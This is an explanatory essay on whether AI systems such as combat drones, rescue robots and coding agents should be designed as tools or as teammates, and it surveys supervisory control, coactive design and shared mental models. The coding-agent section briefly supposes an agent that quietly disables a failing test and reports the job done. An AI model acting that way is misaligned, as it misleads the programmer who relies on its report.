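# Tool or teammate: the dispute between human-autonomy teaming and human-centered AI

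## The two research communities and what they disagree about

Human-autonomy teaming is a field of research and engineering in which people design some machines as team members, with distinct roles, knowledge shared with their human partners, and two-way communication. Human-centered AI is a movement in computer design whose members want powerful machines that stay under human control. Its leading critics of teaming think the word "teammate" misdescribes machines. Both groups study drones, robots, cockpit aids and software that gives advice. Their disagreement affects engineering as well as vocabulary, because a designer who thinks of a machine as a teammate builds it differently from one who thinks of it as a tool.

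### One aircraft, described twice

The US Air Force is buying jet-powered drones, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly beside its crewed fighters. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed one of them, a prototype of Anduril's FQ-44, in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level directives, which software aboard the drone interpreted and executed in real time as maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* describes a separate exercise in which an F-22 sent another drone commands to maneuver, adjust waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and engage an airborne threat.

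One can describe such a drone as a supertool, Ben Shneiderman's term for a highly automated system that extends a person's abilities and stays under that person's control. In this view, the F-22 pilot has gained extra sensors and missiles some distance from the cockpit, and the software is meant to let the pilot move them with little attention. One can also describe the drone as a junior wingman, with its own job in the formation and some duty to help. "Loyal wingman" is a common name for this class of aircraft.

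The choice between tool and teammate first affects who starts an action. A tool waits for an order, and its designer would treat an unrequested change of course as a fault. Pilots expect a wingman to call out a threat they have missed without being asked. Research on human teams supports this expectation. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee review from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cites studies of military tactical teams in training. The most successful teams communicated clearly, helped one another, and identified and began additional tasks when needed. An engineer who wants a drone to show this initiative has to give its software some authority to act without orders and some way of judging when it should not act.

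The choice between tool and teammate also changes what the drone reports. The pilot needs a tool to report its status, such as position, fuel, and whether it has accepted the last command, and needs a teammate to report its intentions and reasons as well. NASA researchers, whose work the committee summarizes, ask for two-way communication about mission goals and rationale, transparency about what the automation is doing and why, and an interface through which the operator can reassign functions during the work. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, cite an experiment with a planner that proposed new routes for a drone. Compliance doubled when participants could see the reason for the change, and it no longer depended on how much they trusted the planner. A builder of supertools could display the same reasons, though, so the two camps disagree less about this than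 about initiative.

The two descriptions also assign responsibility differently. If the drone is a tool, the operator answers for its use and the manufacturer for defects. If it is a wingman, a pilot can say that the drone chose badly. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, a U.S. Air Force announcement from July 2026, reserves every decision to release a weapon for a human operator, so a pilot could not blame the drone for that decision. This is stricter than the 2012 Defense Department policy that the National Academies quote, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not require real-time control.

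### Collaborative Combat Aircraft at the end of 2026

The program is large and moving quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) traces the planning figure of 1,000 aircraft to a 2023 assumption that two drones would accompany each of about 500 advanced crewed fighters. Air Force officials have estimated that a drone might cost a third as much as a crewed fighter, and the Air Force identified $804.4 million for the program in fiscal year 2026.

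In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force awarded production contracts for two Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. Its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* also describes a separate market for the software that flies the missions. Six companies may compete, and a common government-owned architecture lets their products run on different airframes. The Air Force expects to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full license fee only if the software meets operators' needs, so pilots' opinions of the software will affect what the vendor earns.

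The June release gave a goal of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September the goal had grown to at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). Both designs have now fired a missile, Anduril's in July and the General Atomics drone more recently. Rogoway (2026) reported the General Atomics drone's first shot on November 30 in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. According to Rogoway, one of the problems still being tested is how pilots will control the aircraft from the cockpit.

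The program uses teaming language throughout. The June release promises "human-machine teaming", and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, one company's mission software is called "Sidekick". Yet in the published accounts of the flights, a person gives the drone orders, and the drone's autonomy is mostly limited to how it carries them out. Engineers have long called this arrangement supervisory control.

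### Supervisory control and its levels

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the detailed actions. The National Academies trace the term to a 1934 work by Roethlisberger and Dickson, who used it to describe how functions were divided among workers in a production team. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made it a standard term for work with machines.

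In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, a scale of how a person and a computer can divide a decision. At level 1 the person does everything. In the wording commonly used today, the computer suggests one course of action at level 4, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

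A single level of automation describes a CCA poorly. Its software may choose the details of a flight path without human approval, which puts steering around level 7 or higher, while a missile launch needs a human decision. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this by dividing the work a machine can take over into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action.

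In the July missile test, the level of automation differed from stage to stage. An Anduril executive quoted in Breaking Defense (2026) said that the company's software took in a target track and an operator then tasked the aircraft. The operator kept the decision to fire. An Air Force general described the aircraft as able to execute the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters", which is a high level of automation at the last stage. The analysis stage deserves more attention than it usually gets in such descriptions, because an operator who alone decides whether to fire still depends on software if it assembled the information behind that decision.

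According to the National Academies' committee, Sheridan's terms were general descriptions of how people and automation interact. The committee therefore rejects as inaccurate the common interpretation of the scale, in which every gain in machine control is a loss in human control. It adds that supervisory control never assumes that all members participate equally.

### Where automation ends

Automation is technology that carries out a defined task as its designers specified in advance. Autonomy is a machine's capacity and permission to choose its own actions within limits. Much of the case for teaming depends on a difference between the two, but the boundary is hard to define.

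Lyons and colleagues distinguish automation from autonomy by comparing two sophisticated machines on which a pilot's life depends. The pilot sets an autopilot's heading and altitude "much as one might select a floor in an automated elevator", but would recoil from a dangerous mission on which an autonomous drone replaced a trusted human wingman. They argue that the autopilot's function is rigid and easy to check, whereas relying on the drone means ceding control in the belief that it will help when needed. On their account, automation lacks the authority to choose the contexts and conditions in which it operates, while autonomy has some power to direct itself, adapt, and respond to situations its designers did not foresee.

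They also concede that machines are deterministic and algorithmic, so that the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder". If autonomy depends partly on how unpredictable a machine looks to its user, the same drone could be autonomous for a new pilot and automatic for the engineer who wrote its software. They also quote with approval a definition from McNeese and colleagues, which describes autonomy as a technology capable of working with humans as teammates. Adopting this definition assumes much of what the critics dispute.

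The National Academies' committee instead assesses the autonomy of a person or machine by asking whom it is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. A soldier who may act only on an order has low autonomy for that action, while a spacecraft that puts itself into a protective "safe mode" when it detects certain conditions has high autonomy for that function. By the standard of Lyons and colleagues, the safe mode would be automation, because engineers specified the response beforehand. The committee's approach is easier to apply because one can check what a system is permitted to do without judging how intelligent it is.

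### What monitoring costs

Supervisory control leaves the person with a job that people do poorly. Someone who watches a reliable machine for hours has little to detect, and their attention drifts. A person who has not been making the small decisions also understands the situation less well when a large one arrives, and their skills fade without practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of these problems in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch for failures and take over in the hardest moments, with less practice than before. Lyons and colleagues likewise report that, across decades of research, automation has often added considerable complexity for the people who monitor it.

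These drawbacks matter for any promise that a human stays in charge. According to the National Academies, a NATO working group concluded that meaningful control over an AI system requires freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behavior, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. An inattentive supervisor keeps the formal right to intervene but loses the understanding needed to use it well. A fighter pilot directing two drones probably has too much to attend to, and may also run short of time and understanding.

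Both communities offer a remedy. Teaming researchers want a machine that provides the information a person needs without being asked and adjusts as the work changes. Advocates of human-centered AI want controls and displays that keep the person active.

### Colleague and instrument

Both outlooks are older than the two fields. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership between people and computers, in which computers would help formulate problems as well as solve them and take part in thinking that has to happen in real time. He imagined directing a battle with the machines of the day. The commander would formulate a problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. A week later the computer would calculate for 47 seconds and produce a sheet of numbers 20 feet long, but the numbers would only suggest a tactic to explore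 further, and the battle would already be over.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, quotes Licklider's wish to think with a computer as one does "with a colleague whose competence supplements your own", and reads it as a vision of co-equal partnership. The division of labor Tong then describes is less equal. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine preparatory work.

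Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, started from the person's abilities. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) aimed to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and derive solutions. Engelbart treated a trained human being, together with language, artifacts and methods, as the unit of design, and counted the computer among the artifacts. Tong traces today's machine teammates to Licklider and Shneiderman's supertools to Engelbart. This is not a division between military and civilian work, since *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) was a contract report to the Air Force Office of Scientific Research.

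A machine colleague for pilots became a research goal in the 1980s. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded Pilot's Associate, a set of cooperating expert systems meant to assess the situation, plan, and monitor the aircraft's condition for the pilot of a single-seat fighter.

Military and aerospace institutions still do much of the research on teaming. Lyons and a co-author are at the Air Force Research Laboratory, which also requested the National Academies' study, and NASA and NATO have run their own projects. The researchers are mostly human-factors psychologists, roboticists and computer scientists. They study drones, cockpit systems, robots and software agents that take a crew member's place, and are interested in missions that can't be specified in detail in advance. Teaming also appeals because it might allow missions to be done with fewer soldiers.

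Human-centered AI grew out of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and has no single patron of comparable importance. Most people in the field work in universities and technology companies. Its best-known advocate, Shneiderman, is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. The field's typical examples are cameras, design software, household appliances and devices that a person operates from a distance. The two communities' different examples probably explain some of their disagreement. Photo-editing software can wait for its user with almost no harm, but a drone that waits for an answer over a jammed radio link may be lost.

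### Three questions in one dispute

The two communities disagree about what these machines are, how engineers should design them, and how to describe them to the people who use them. Writers on both sides tend to argue about all three questions at once, though answering one does not settle the others.

The National Academies' committee treats what machines are now as a separate question from how to design them. It judges that current AI systems fall substantially short of the criteria for an effective teammate, but it still recommends the teaming metaphor to researchers and designers because the criteria give them something to build toward. The committee also rejects the idea that being on a team makes a machine a person's equal in responsibility or authority. It reports general agreement in the teaming literature that a human should be in charge, citing Shneiderman among others.

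The committee quotes his objection that talk of a perfect teammate may leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed". This objection is mainly about how machines are described, and it can be tested by experiment, unlike claims about the nature of machines. A researcher can describe the same drone, running the same software, as a wingman to one group of pilots and a weapon system to another, and measure whether the two groups rely on it differently.

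## What a machine must do to count as a teammate

To show that "teammate" misdescribes a drone, a critic needs a standard for using the word correctly, and researchers have proposed several. Some concern how people and machines share the work, one adds a minimum level of autonomy, and another concerns only what the human partner believes. A machine can meet one standard and fail another, so two researchers can agree about everything a drone does and still disagree about whether to call it a teammate.

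### Roles, interdependence and a common goal

The oldest standard comes from research on human teams. In 1992 the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues defined a team, in the National Academies' paraphrase, as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and come together to address a particular goal. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023), a literature review, adds from Salas's work that members usually hold their roles for a limited time. A flight crew fits this definition, and so does a group that forms for one rescue and then disbands.

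Interdependence is the hardest requirement to meet. Ten clerks who process separate forms in one office have the same employer and perhaps the same goal, but none has to adjust to what the others do. A pilot and a navigator have different jobs, and each needs the other's results. The National Academies' committee regards this combination of different roles and interdependence as the main difference between a team and a group.

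The committee concludes that an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently. The committee seems to need "responsibilities" only in the sense of jobs. A machine can be responsible for navigation in this sense, even though it cannot answer for a crash at an inquiry. Lyons and colleagues also require little of a machine's goals. A military team takes its overall objectives from its parent organization, so a machine partner can pursue immediate goals without evaluating the whole mission or having general intelligence.

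This definition is broad enough to include an autopilot, which few people on either side of the dispute would call a teammate. An autopilot has a distinct job. The pilot depends on it to hold the aircraft steady, it depends on the headings the pilot enters, and both contribute to a safe arrival. A stricter definition from management research, which Lyons and colleagues quote, also requires members to interact socially and maintain the team's boundaries. That excludes the autopilot, but would probably also exclude many of the machines that teaming researchers study.

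### A minimum of autonomy

Thomas O'Neill, an organizational psychologist at the University of Calgary, and his colleagues added a condition about the machine. While reviewing experiments on human-autonomy teams, they found that researchers used the term loosely, often for ordinary automation. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill describes the need to "draw a line in the sand". To qualify for the review, as 76 studies did, a study had to involve two or more team members working interdependently toward a common goal, and at least one had to be an autonomous agent with a unique role and some degree of agency.

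To count as a teammate, a machine must have a certain "degree of agency." Stensrud et al. (2023) quote the review's description of an autonomous agent as a computer entity with "a partial or high degree of self-governance" in making decisions, adapting and communicating. O'Neill and his colleagues graded self-governance using the levels of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens developed. For example, a route planner that lists options and waits has almost no self-governance, while one that changes the route and then informs the pilot has a good deal.

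Berretta and colleagues object that these levels are too crude to describe complex interactions between people and machines, and that they leave out the human's perspective. Another problem is that the levels measure how a person and a machine divide decisions, while teamwork depends on how their work connects. A drone that flies a whole mission without contacting anyone is highly autonomous but isn't working as part of a team. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) called levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" as a model for designing human-machine teams, largely because they take too little account of interdependence.

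O'Neill's other conditions would exclude that drone, since nobody works interdependently with it. They are less help with the autopilot, which makes thousands of small corrections without human approval. Whether these corrections count as self-governance or a fixed response depends on where automation ends, which the threshold was supposed to settle. O'Neill is unsure that the criterion is sufficient. He leaves for future work whether people will see an agent that meets it as a teammate or a tool, and he notes that some studies did not establish how their participants saw the agent.

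### Teammate-likeness

Kevin Wynne and Joseph Lyons defined "autonomous agent teammate-likeness" as the extent to which an operator perceives a machine as a teammate "rather than simply an instrumental tool". As Lyons and colleagues summarize the model, this perception depends on the machine's apparent agency, its benevolence, its interdependence with the operator, the richness of its communication, how well the two are synchronized, and its focus on the team. Two operators can therefore rate the same machine differently.

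Some evidence supports the model. Lyons and others asked workers about technologies that the workers considered intelligent, and about a third called theirs a teammate. The reasons workers gave fitted the six factors, although many also mentioned "humanness", which the model does not list separately. In a later study, participants read stories about technologies that scored high or low on the factors. Interdependence, rich communication and team focus were each linked to stronger commitment to the technology. These participants only read about the technology, though, and might have felt differently after working with it for a month.

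People also form such perceptions easily. In a laboratory experiment with 56 people, reported in *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon told some participants that they were interdependent with a computer, and those participants came to feel that they and the computer were a team. Robot vacuum cleaners have had a similar effect with no experimenter present. Groom's *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* (2008) cites a study of families who owned a Roomba, half of whom developed a social relationship with it. They named the robot and talked to it, and some arranged "play dates" so that several Roombas could clean together.

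Teammate-likeness is a poor test of whether a machine can do a teammate's work. Wynne and Lyons offered it as a measure of perception, and it suits that purpose well. A pilot who believes a drone is looking out for her may fly differently whether or not the belief is true.

### The autopilot and the wingman

Lyons and colleagues think more than perception is involved, and they call the distinction between an autopilot and an autonomous wingman "qualitative and real". A pilot with an autonomous wingman has to trust it to help, and also has to wonder whether it understands the threats as the pilot does and whether the two can communicate well enough to keep up with events. They argue that people handle such questions with social habits that evolved in group foraging and warfare, and they cite research linking human cooperation to distinct forms of neural processing. A pilot who could use those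 habits with a machine would coordinate with it more fluently.

To show where this applies, they compare machines by autonomy, interdependence and perceived human-likeness. Paro, a companion robot in the form of a baby seal, is high on human-likeness and low on the other two. Robots in a manufacturing cell exchange parts with a person, so interdependence is high, but their autonomy is only moderate and nobody needs to believe they have good intentions. The autonomous wingman is high on all three. The pilot flying with it cannot verify every decision and, without some belief in its goodwill, would spend the flight monitoring and second-guessing it.

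Lyons and colleagues present this scheme as a hypothesis, and the evolutionary and neural evidence concerns cooperation between people. They also concede that the line between automation and autonomy depends on the observer, which limits what their argument can prove. If both machines are deterministic, the difference is in how the pilot has to relate to them. That difference can be real and matter to a designer without dividing machines into two kinds.

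It also has the odd result that a machine can become less of a teammate as a person gets to know it. Lyons and colleagues say that a social context may be unnecessary when a person can precisely predict what a machine will do. Suppose a pilot has flown with the same drone for three years and can anticipate its every turn. By this reasoning, the drone has become more like a tool, though the same predictability would make a human wingman a better teammate.

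### What joint activity requires

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) gives the most influential list of requirements for machine teammates. It starts from what people do when they coordinate over an extended series of actions. The four basic requirements are that participants agree to work together, can predict one another, can direct one another, and maintain common ground.

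The agreement, which they call the Basic Compact, is often unspoken. Each party agrees to work toward shared goals, set aside some of its own short-term goals, repair misunderstandings, and give notice before dropping out. Drivers on a public road have a compact of this kind. Someone rushing a passenger to the hospital may break the usual rules but can turn on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers that the car will no longer behave as they expect.

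Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and use to interpret one another, and they must constantly maintain it. At an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large display that everyone could see. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he called the man to make sure.

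Members of skilled teams learn to predict one another through long experience, and organizations with high turnover rely on fixed procedures instead. Direction means deliberately changing what another party is doing as conditions and priorities change. Prediction and direction are both mutual requirements in a human team, where a junior member can redirect a senior one by pointing out a danger.

Klein and colleagues turn these requirements into ten challenges for designers. An agent must enter the compact, model what the other participants intend and whether they are in difficulty, act predictably, and accept direction. It must make its status and intentions obvious and interpret the signals of others. It must also be able to negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help manage attention, and limit the effort that coordination takes.

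Klein and colleagues' best examples of failure come from aviation. Flight management systems often left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. When ice builds up on a wing, automation can compensate for the uneven lift without alerting the crew. They may learn of the problem only when the automation nears the limit of its authority, and they must then take over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to control. Designers usually respond by adding an alarm at a fixed threshold. According to Klein and colleagues, such alarms tend to sound either too early, and therefore too often, or too late. A human copilot would probably have mentioned earlier that the controls felt wrong.

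The requirements can conflict. An agent that adapts to its operator's working style becomes harder to predict, and the operator may become reluctant to adapt in return. Each status report takes some attention, so a more observable agent can also take more effort to work with.

In 2004 Klein and colleagues judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter the kind of compact people make with each other. They thought that agents might eventually join teams as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing much of what matters. Membership is then a matter of degree. This view also gives a better reason than predictability for not counting an autopilot as a teammate. An autopilot obeys the pilot and behaves as expected, but it cannot notice that the pilot is overwhelmed or question a heading that leads into a storm.

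### Coactive design

Engineers find a list of this kind hard to use. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, complain that models of teamwork mostly list desirable characteristics, such as clear roles and effective communication, and give little practical guidance to someone writing control software. Two of them, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, had worked on the ten challenges. Their method reduces most of the ten to three properties that a designer can specify:

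- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of its knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on them when planning.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The aim is to have enough of each to support the work, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

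How much a machine must do to count as a teammate depends on how it and the people it works with rely on each other. Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard dependencies, in which one party cannot do the job without the other, from soft ones, in which it could manage alone but would do better with help. They suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies, such as when one colleague tells another "Watch your step." Meeting one dependency can also create another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog for navigation has to control where the dog goes.

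The main tool is an interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the task into steps and lists the capacities each step requires, including knowledge, skills, sensing and resources. The remaining columns show the possible ways to pair a performer with a supporter for each step. Colors show what each party can contribute. The performer is green if it can do the step alone, yellow if it can do so but not fully reliably, orange if it can do so only with help, and red if it cannot do the step. The supporter is green if its help would improve efficiency, yellow if it would improve reliability, orange if it is required, and red if the supporter cannot help.

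### A robot at a closed door

Suppose a two-legged robot enters a smoky building to look for survivors. Its operator sits in a truck outside, watches the robot's camera feed, and works with a half-second delay. The ratings below are hypothetical, and a real design team would take them from tests.

| Step | Capacity required | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs remotely | Robot supports |
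|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the door handle | Recognize a handle in the image | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Red |
| Decide whether to open | Measure heat and judge the fire risk | Orange | Orange | Orange | Orange |
| Grip and turn the handle | Position the hand accurately | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Stay upright as the door swings | React in a fraction of a second | Green | Red | Red | Not viable |
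| Search the whole floor | Plan a route and remember it | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

The decision to open the door is orange throughout because the robot and the operator depend on each other. The robot can measure the heat but relies on the operator to judge the danger, which the operator cannot do without the robot's measurement. The designer has to support this exchange, whoever formally makes the decision. The operator must be able to see the temperature reading and the image (observability). The robot must always stop and ask before opening a door (predictability), and the operator's answer must change what it does (directability).

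The operator can't help the robot balance with a half-second delay, so the engineers have to make its balance as reliable as they can. Neither the robot nor the operator is fully reliable with the handle, so the designer would do well to support both arrangements and let the operator try if the robot misses. The robot could search the floor alone, but an operator who knows that children hide under beds can save it time. A designer who asked only which jobs to automate would probably overlook this last kind of help.

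The table also raises the question of what a robot should do when its user doesn't answer. In an example Johnson and colleagues take from earlier work by Terrence Fong, a robot sent its user a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. That may be sensible for a pile of rocks, but at a hot door the designer might want the robot to wait or withdraw.

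Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. Johnson's team first used a recorded script to automate the grasping and lifting. The robot could not verify its own grasp, and with the script the operator could no longer verify it either, which led to "many frustrating failures". The team then let the operator step through the script, and finally change, repeat or skip any step. In the competition they used about 50 scripts over five runs of the hose task. Half needed some intervention and eight failed to accomplish their purpose, but the team recovered from all eight failures.

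Their team finished first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The result shows that a close partnership between operator and robot could win a contest even though the organizers had restricted bandwidth to encourage autonomy. It is weaker evidence for the method, because strong engineers might have won anyway, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without it. Using the method also doesn't require thinking of the robot as a colleague. Shneiderman's followers could fill in the same table for a supertool, though they might be less interested in the columns where the robot helps the operator.

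### Needs and inner states

In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, argued that it was a mistake to try to make robots into teammates. They held that a successful teammate needs humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that because robots have neither, people would distrust them and reject them from their teams. A decade earlier, Nass had helped show that people readily feel they are on a team with a computer. The two positions are compatible if people form this feeling easily but lose it when serious trouble arises.

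Groom restated the argument the following year. She wrote that research on human teams shows that successful teammates share a goal and mental models, put the group's needs before their own, see interdependence as positive, know and fulfill their roles, and trust one another. A rescuer in a burning building wants to survive, protect the others and find the victims, and colleagues can use those motives to understand what the rescuer does. A robot has a few simple goals set by a person. Even if one of those goals is to avoid danger, the robot might walk into the fire and stay there until it was destroyed, and its human partners would probably feel frustrated and betrayed.

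Putting the group first is the hardest of these requirements for a machine. A tired soldier who stays awake to guard the others protects them and also gives evidence of loyalty, because sleep was tempting. A robot that stands guard all night provides the same protection, but it gives no evidence of loyalty because it isn't tempted to sleep. A machine can more easily do what Klein and colleagues ask, which is to relax its short-term goals for the sake of joint ones. For example, a drone can abandon its planned route to help another aircraft without giving up anything it cares about.

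Defenders of teaming reply that a machine only needs to perform a teammate's function. The National Academies hold that the word "teammate" does not imply humanness, since people already form good teams with animals. Groom partly concedes the point, allowing that a robot might rely on a system that serves a similar purpose to mental models, provided that it looks like a mental model to the people involved. If a machine guard keeps watch, the people sleeping are safe whatever its motives. They still need a reason to expect it to keep watch, but its test record and their opinion of its makers can provide one. Lyons and colleagues cite an earlier argument that people who credit automation with benevolence are really crediting its designer.

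The reply works best where people have already watched the machine in similar conditions. Inner states matter more in new situations, because people predict a human colleague's behavior partly by imagining what they would do themselves. According to Klein and colleagues, this method usually fails with machines. Lyons and colleagues describe software that learned to play a cooperative spaceship game and spun its ship around as it flew, for no reason its partners could see. A human partner still cooperated with it, and could learn by playing that the spinning was harmless. A rescue team whose robot did something equally strange in a burning building would have little time to learn whether the behavior was harmless.

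### One coding agent, several verdicts

These standards are harder to apply to software agents than to the autopilot. In 2026, a programmer at a payments company might ask a coding agent to find out why some refunds fail. The agent would read the code, form a plan, edit several files, run the tests and report back. It would need the programmer's permission to release the change.

| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
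|---|---|---|
| Salas: roles, interdependence, common goal | Depends on the workflow | The agent has a role, but a programmer who hands over the problem and collects the result barely coordinates with it |
| O'Neill: partial or high self-governance | Passes, given a distinct role and interdependent work | It chooses its own steps and adapts when a test fails |
| Wynne and Lyons: teammate-likeness | Varies with the programmer | The standard measures a perception |
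| Klein: requirements of joint activity | Passes in part | It can explain its plan and accept correction, but may see little of what the programmer is doing |
| Groom and Nass: humanlike mental models and a sense of self | Fails on a strict reading | Nobody has shown that it has needs of its own to put second |

A change in the agent's permissions can weaken its case as a teammate under one of these definitions and strengthen it under another. Suppose the company keeps the same software but now requires the programmer to approve every edit. The agent has less self-governance, so it drops closer to O'Neill's threshold. But the programmer and the agent now have to consult each other throughout the job, so they are more interdependent and look more like a team by Salas's definition.

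People may not see a machine as a teammate even when it is capable of being one. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teaming, reports that people tend to view AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate, and often find working with it less meaningful than working with a person. But a subordinate can also be a teammate, as a copilot is.

The agent's greatest advantage over the machines of the 2000s is in conversation. Groom considered this the most basic requirement of a teammate and wrote in 2008 that no robot had come close to meeting it. A coding agent can now both accept a goal and discuss it. For example, it might point out that the quickest fix would refund some customers twice, and propose a slower fix. It is more likely to have trouble with the rest of the compact. An agent that works only through text and files may not notice that the programmer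 has misread its last report. If it quietly disables a test it cannot pass and then reports that the job is done, it has left the joint work without giving notice, which Klein and colleagues warned against.

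## Shared mental models and coordination with machine teammates

To warn the others of trouble, a teammate has to know what they need to hear and when. Members of a practiced crew often supply such information before anyone asks. Psychologists attribute this to a shared mental model, meaning compatible knowledge of the task, the equipment, the roles and one another. Researchers can partly measure this knowledge in people. They have also had a program act as the pilot in a small drone crew and recorded how well the crew worked together.

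A mental model is a simplified picture of how something works, which a person uses to describe it, explain it and predict what it will do. The model can be useful without being correct. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, repeats Donald Norman's example of people who clear a calculator many more times than necessary, a habit that works even though they misunderstand the machine.

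### Four kinds of shared knowledge

In 1993 Janis Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Sharolyn Converse extended the idea of mental models from individuals to teams, as a way to study how teams train. They argued that members with similar models can predict one another's needs and actions more accurately, and so perform better. According to the National Academies, the 1993 account includes four kinds of knowledge, about equipment, the task, teamwork and teammates.

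In a crew of three flying a reconnaissance drone from the ground, the navigator plans the route, the pilot controls heading, altitude and speed, and the photographer operates the camera. A photographer who knows the equipment, including how slowly the aircraft climbs, will ask for more altitude well before the target. A pilot who knows the task understands that the camera settings depend on altitude and speed. The pilot's knowledge of teamwork includes knowing that the photographer expects her to provide those two figures before the aircraft arrives. Knowledge of teammates is more personal. A pilot who knows that this photographer is new and slow to focus can reduce speed earlier than usual.

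In team research, members "push" information when they volunteer it and "pull" it when they ask for it. *High-performing trauma teams*, a study of emergency medicine, treats pushing by the team leader as one behavioral marker of a shared mental model. According to DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), anticipation matters so much to medical and military teams because their work is fast and each member's actions depend heavily on the others'. They place software design and management consulting teams at the other end of the spectrum.

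The theory has experimental support. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), 56 pairs of students flew missions on a flight-combat simulator. Pairs with more similar models of the task and of the team later worked together better and performed better. Better teamwork accounted for the link between similar models and performance. However, the researchers measured the students' models rather than assigning them, so the pairs' ability may explain both their similar models and their performance.

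### Similarity and accuracy

Crew members can all agree and still be wrong, so researchers measure the similarity of their mental models separately from the accuracy. Similarity is how closely the members' models match one another, and accuracy is how closely each model matches a good model of the work. Neither requires every member to know everything; a navigator, for example, does not need to know how to focus a camera. The National Academies' committee expects knowledge to differ on a team whose members have different jobs.

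Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe a common way to measure the similarity and accuracy of crew members' mental models. Each member is given a list of terms and rates how closely every pair, such as "altitude" and "zoom", is related. An algorithm called Pathfinder turns each member's ratings into a network that keeps only the most important links. Similarity is the proportion of links that two members' networks share. Accuracy comes from comparing each member's network with a reference network.

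Here is a small hypothetical example with four terms, in which 5 means closely related and 1 means hardly related.

| Pair | Pilot's rating | Photographer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude and airspeed | 5 | 2 |
| Altitude and zoom | 4 | 5 |
| Zoom and shutter speed | 3 | 4 |
| Airspeed and shutter speed | 2 | 5 |
| Altitude and shutter speed | 1 | 1 |
| Airspeed and zoom | 1 | 1 |

A standard version of Pathfinder drops a direct link if there is an indirect path on which every step has a higher rating. The pilot rated airspeed and shutter speed at 2. The path between them through altitude and zoom has steps rated 5, 4 and 3, so Pathfinder drops the direct link. Applying this rule to every pair leaves the pilot with the first three links in the table and the photographer with the second, third and fourth. The two networks share two of the four links that appear in either, so their similarity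 is 2/4, or 0.5.

Suppose the reference network, taken from experts, links altitude with airspeed, altitude with zoom, and airspeed with shutter speed. By the same calculation, each member's accuracy is also 0.5. If the photographer then adopts all of the pilot's ratings, similarity rises to 1, but average accuracy stays at 0.5. The crew also no longer has a member who directly links airspeed with shutter speed, so a fast pass over the target may unexpectedly blur the picture.

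### When one member is a program

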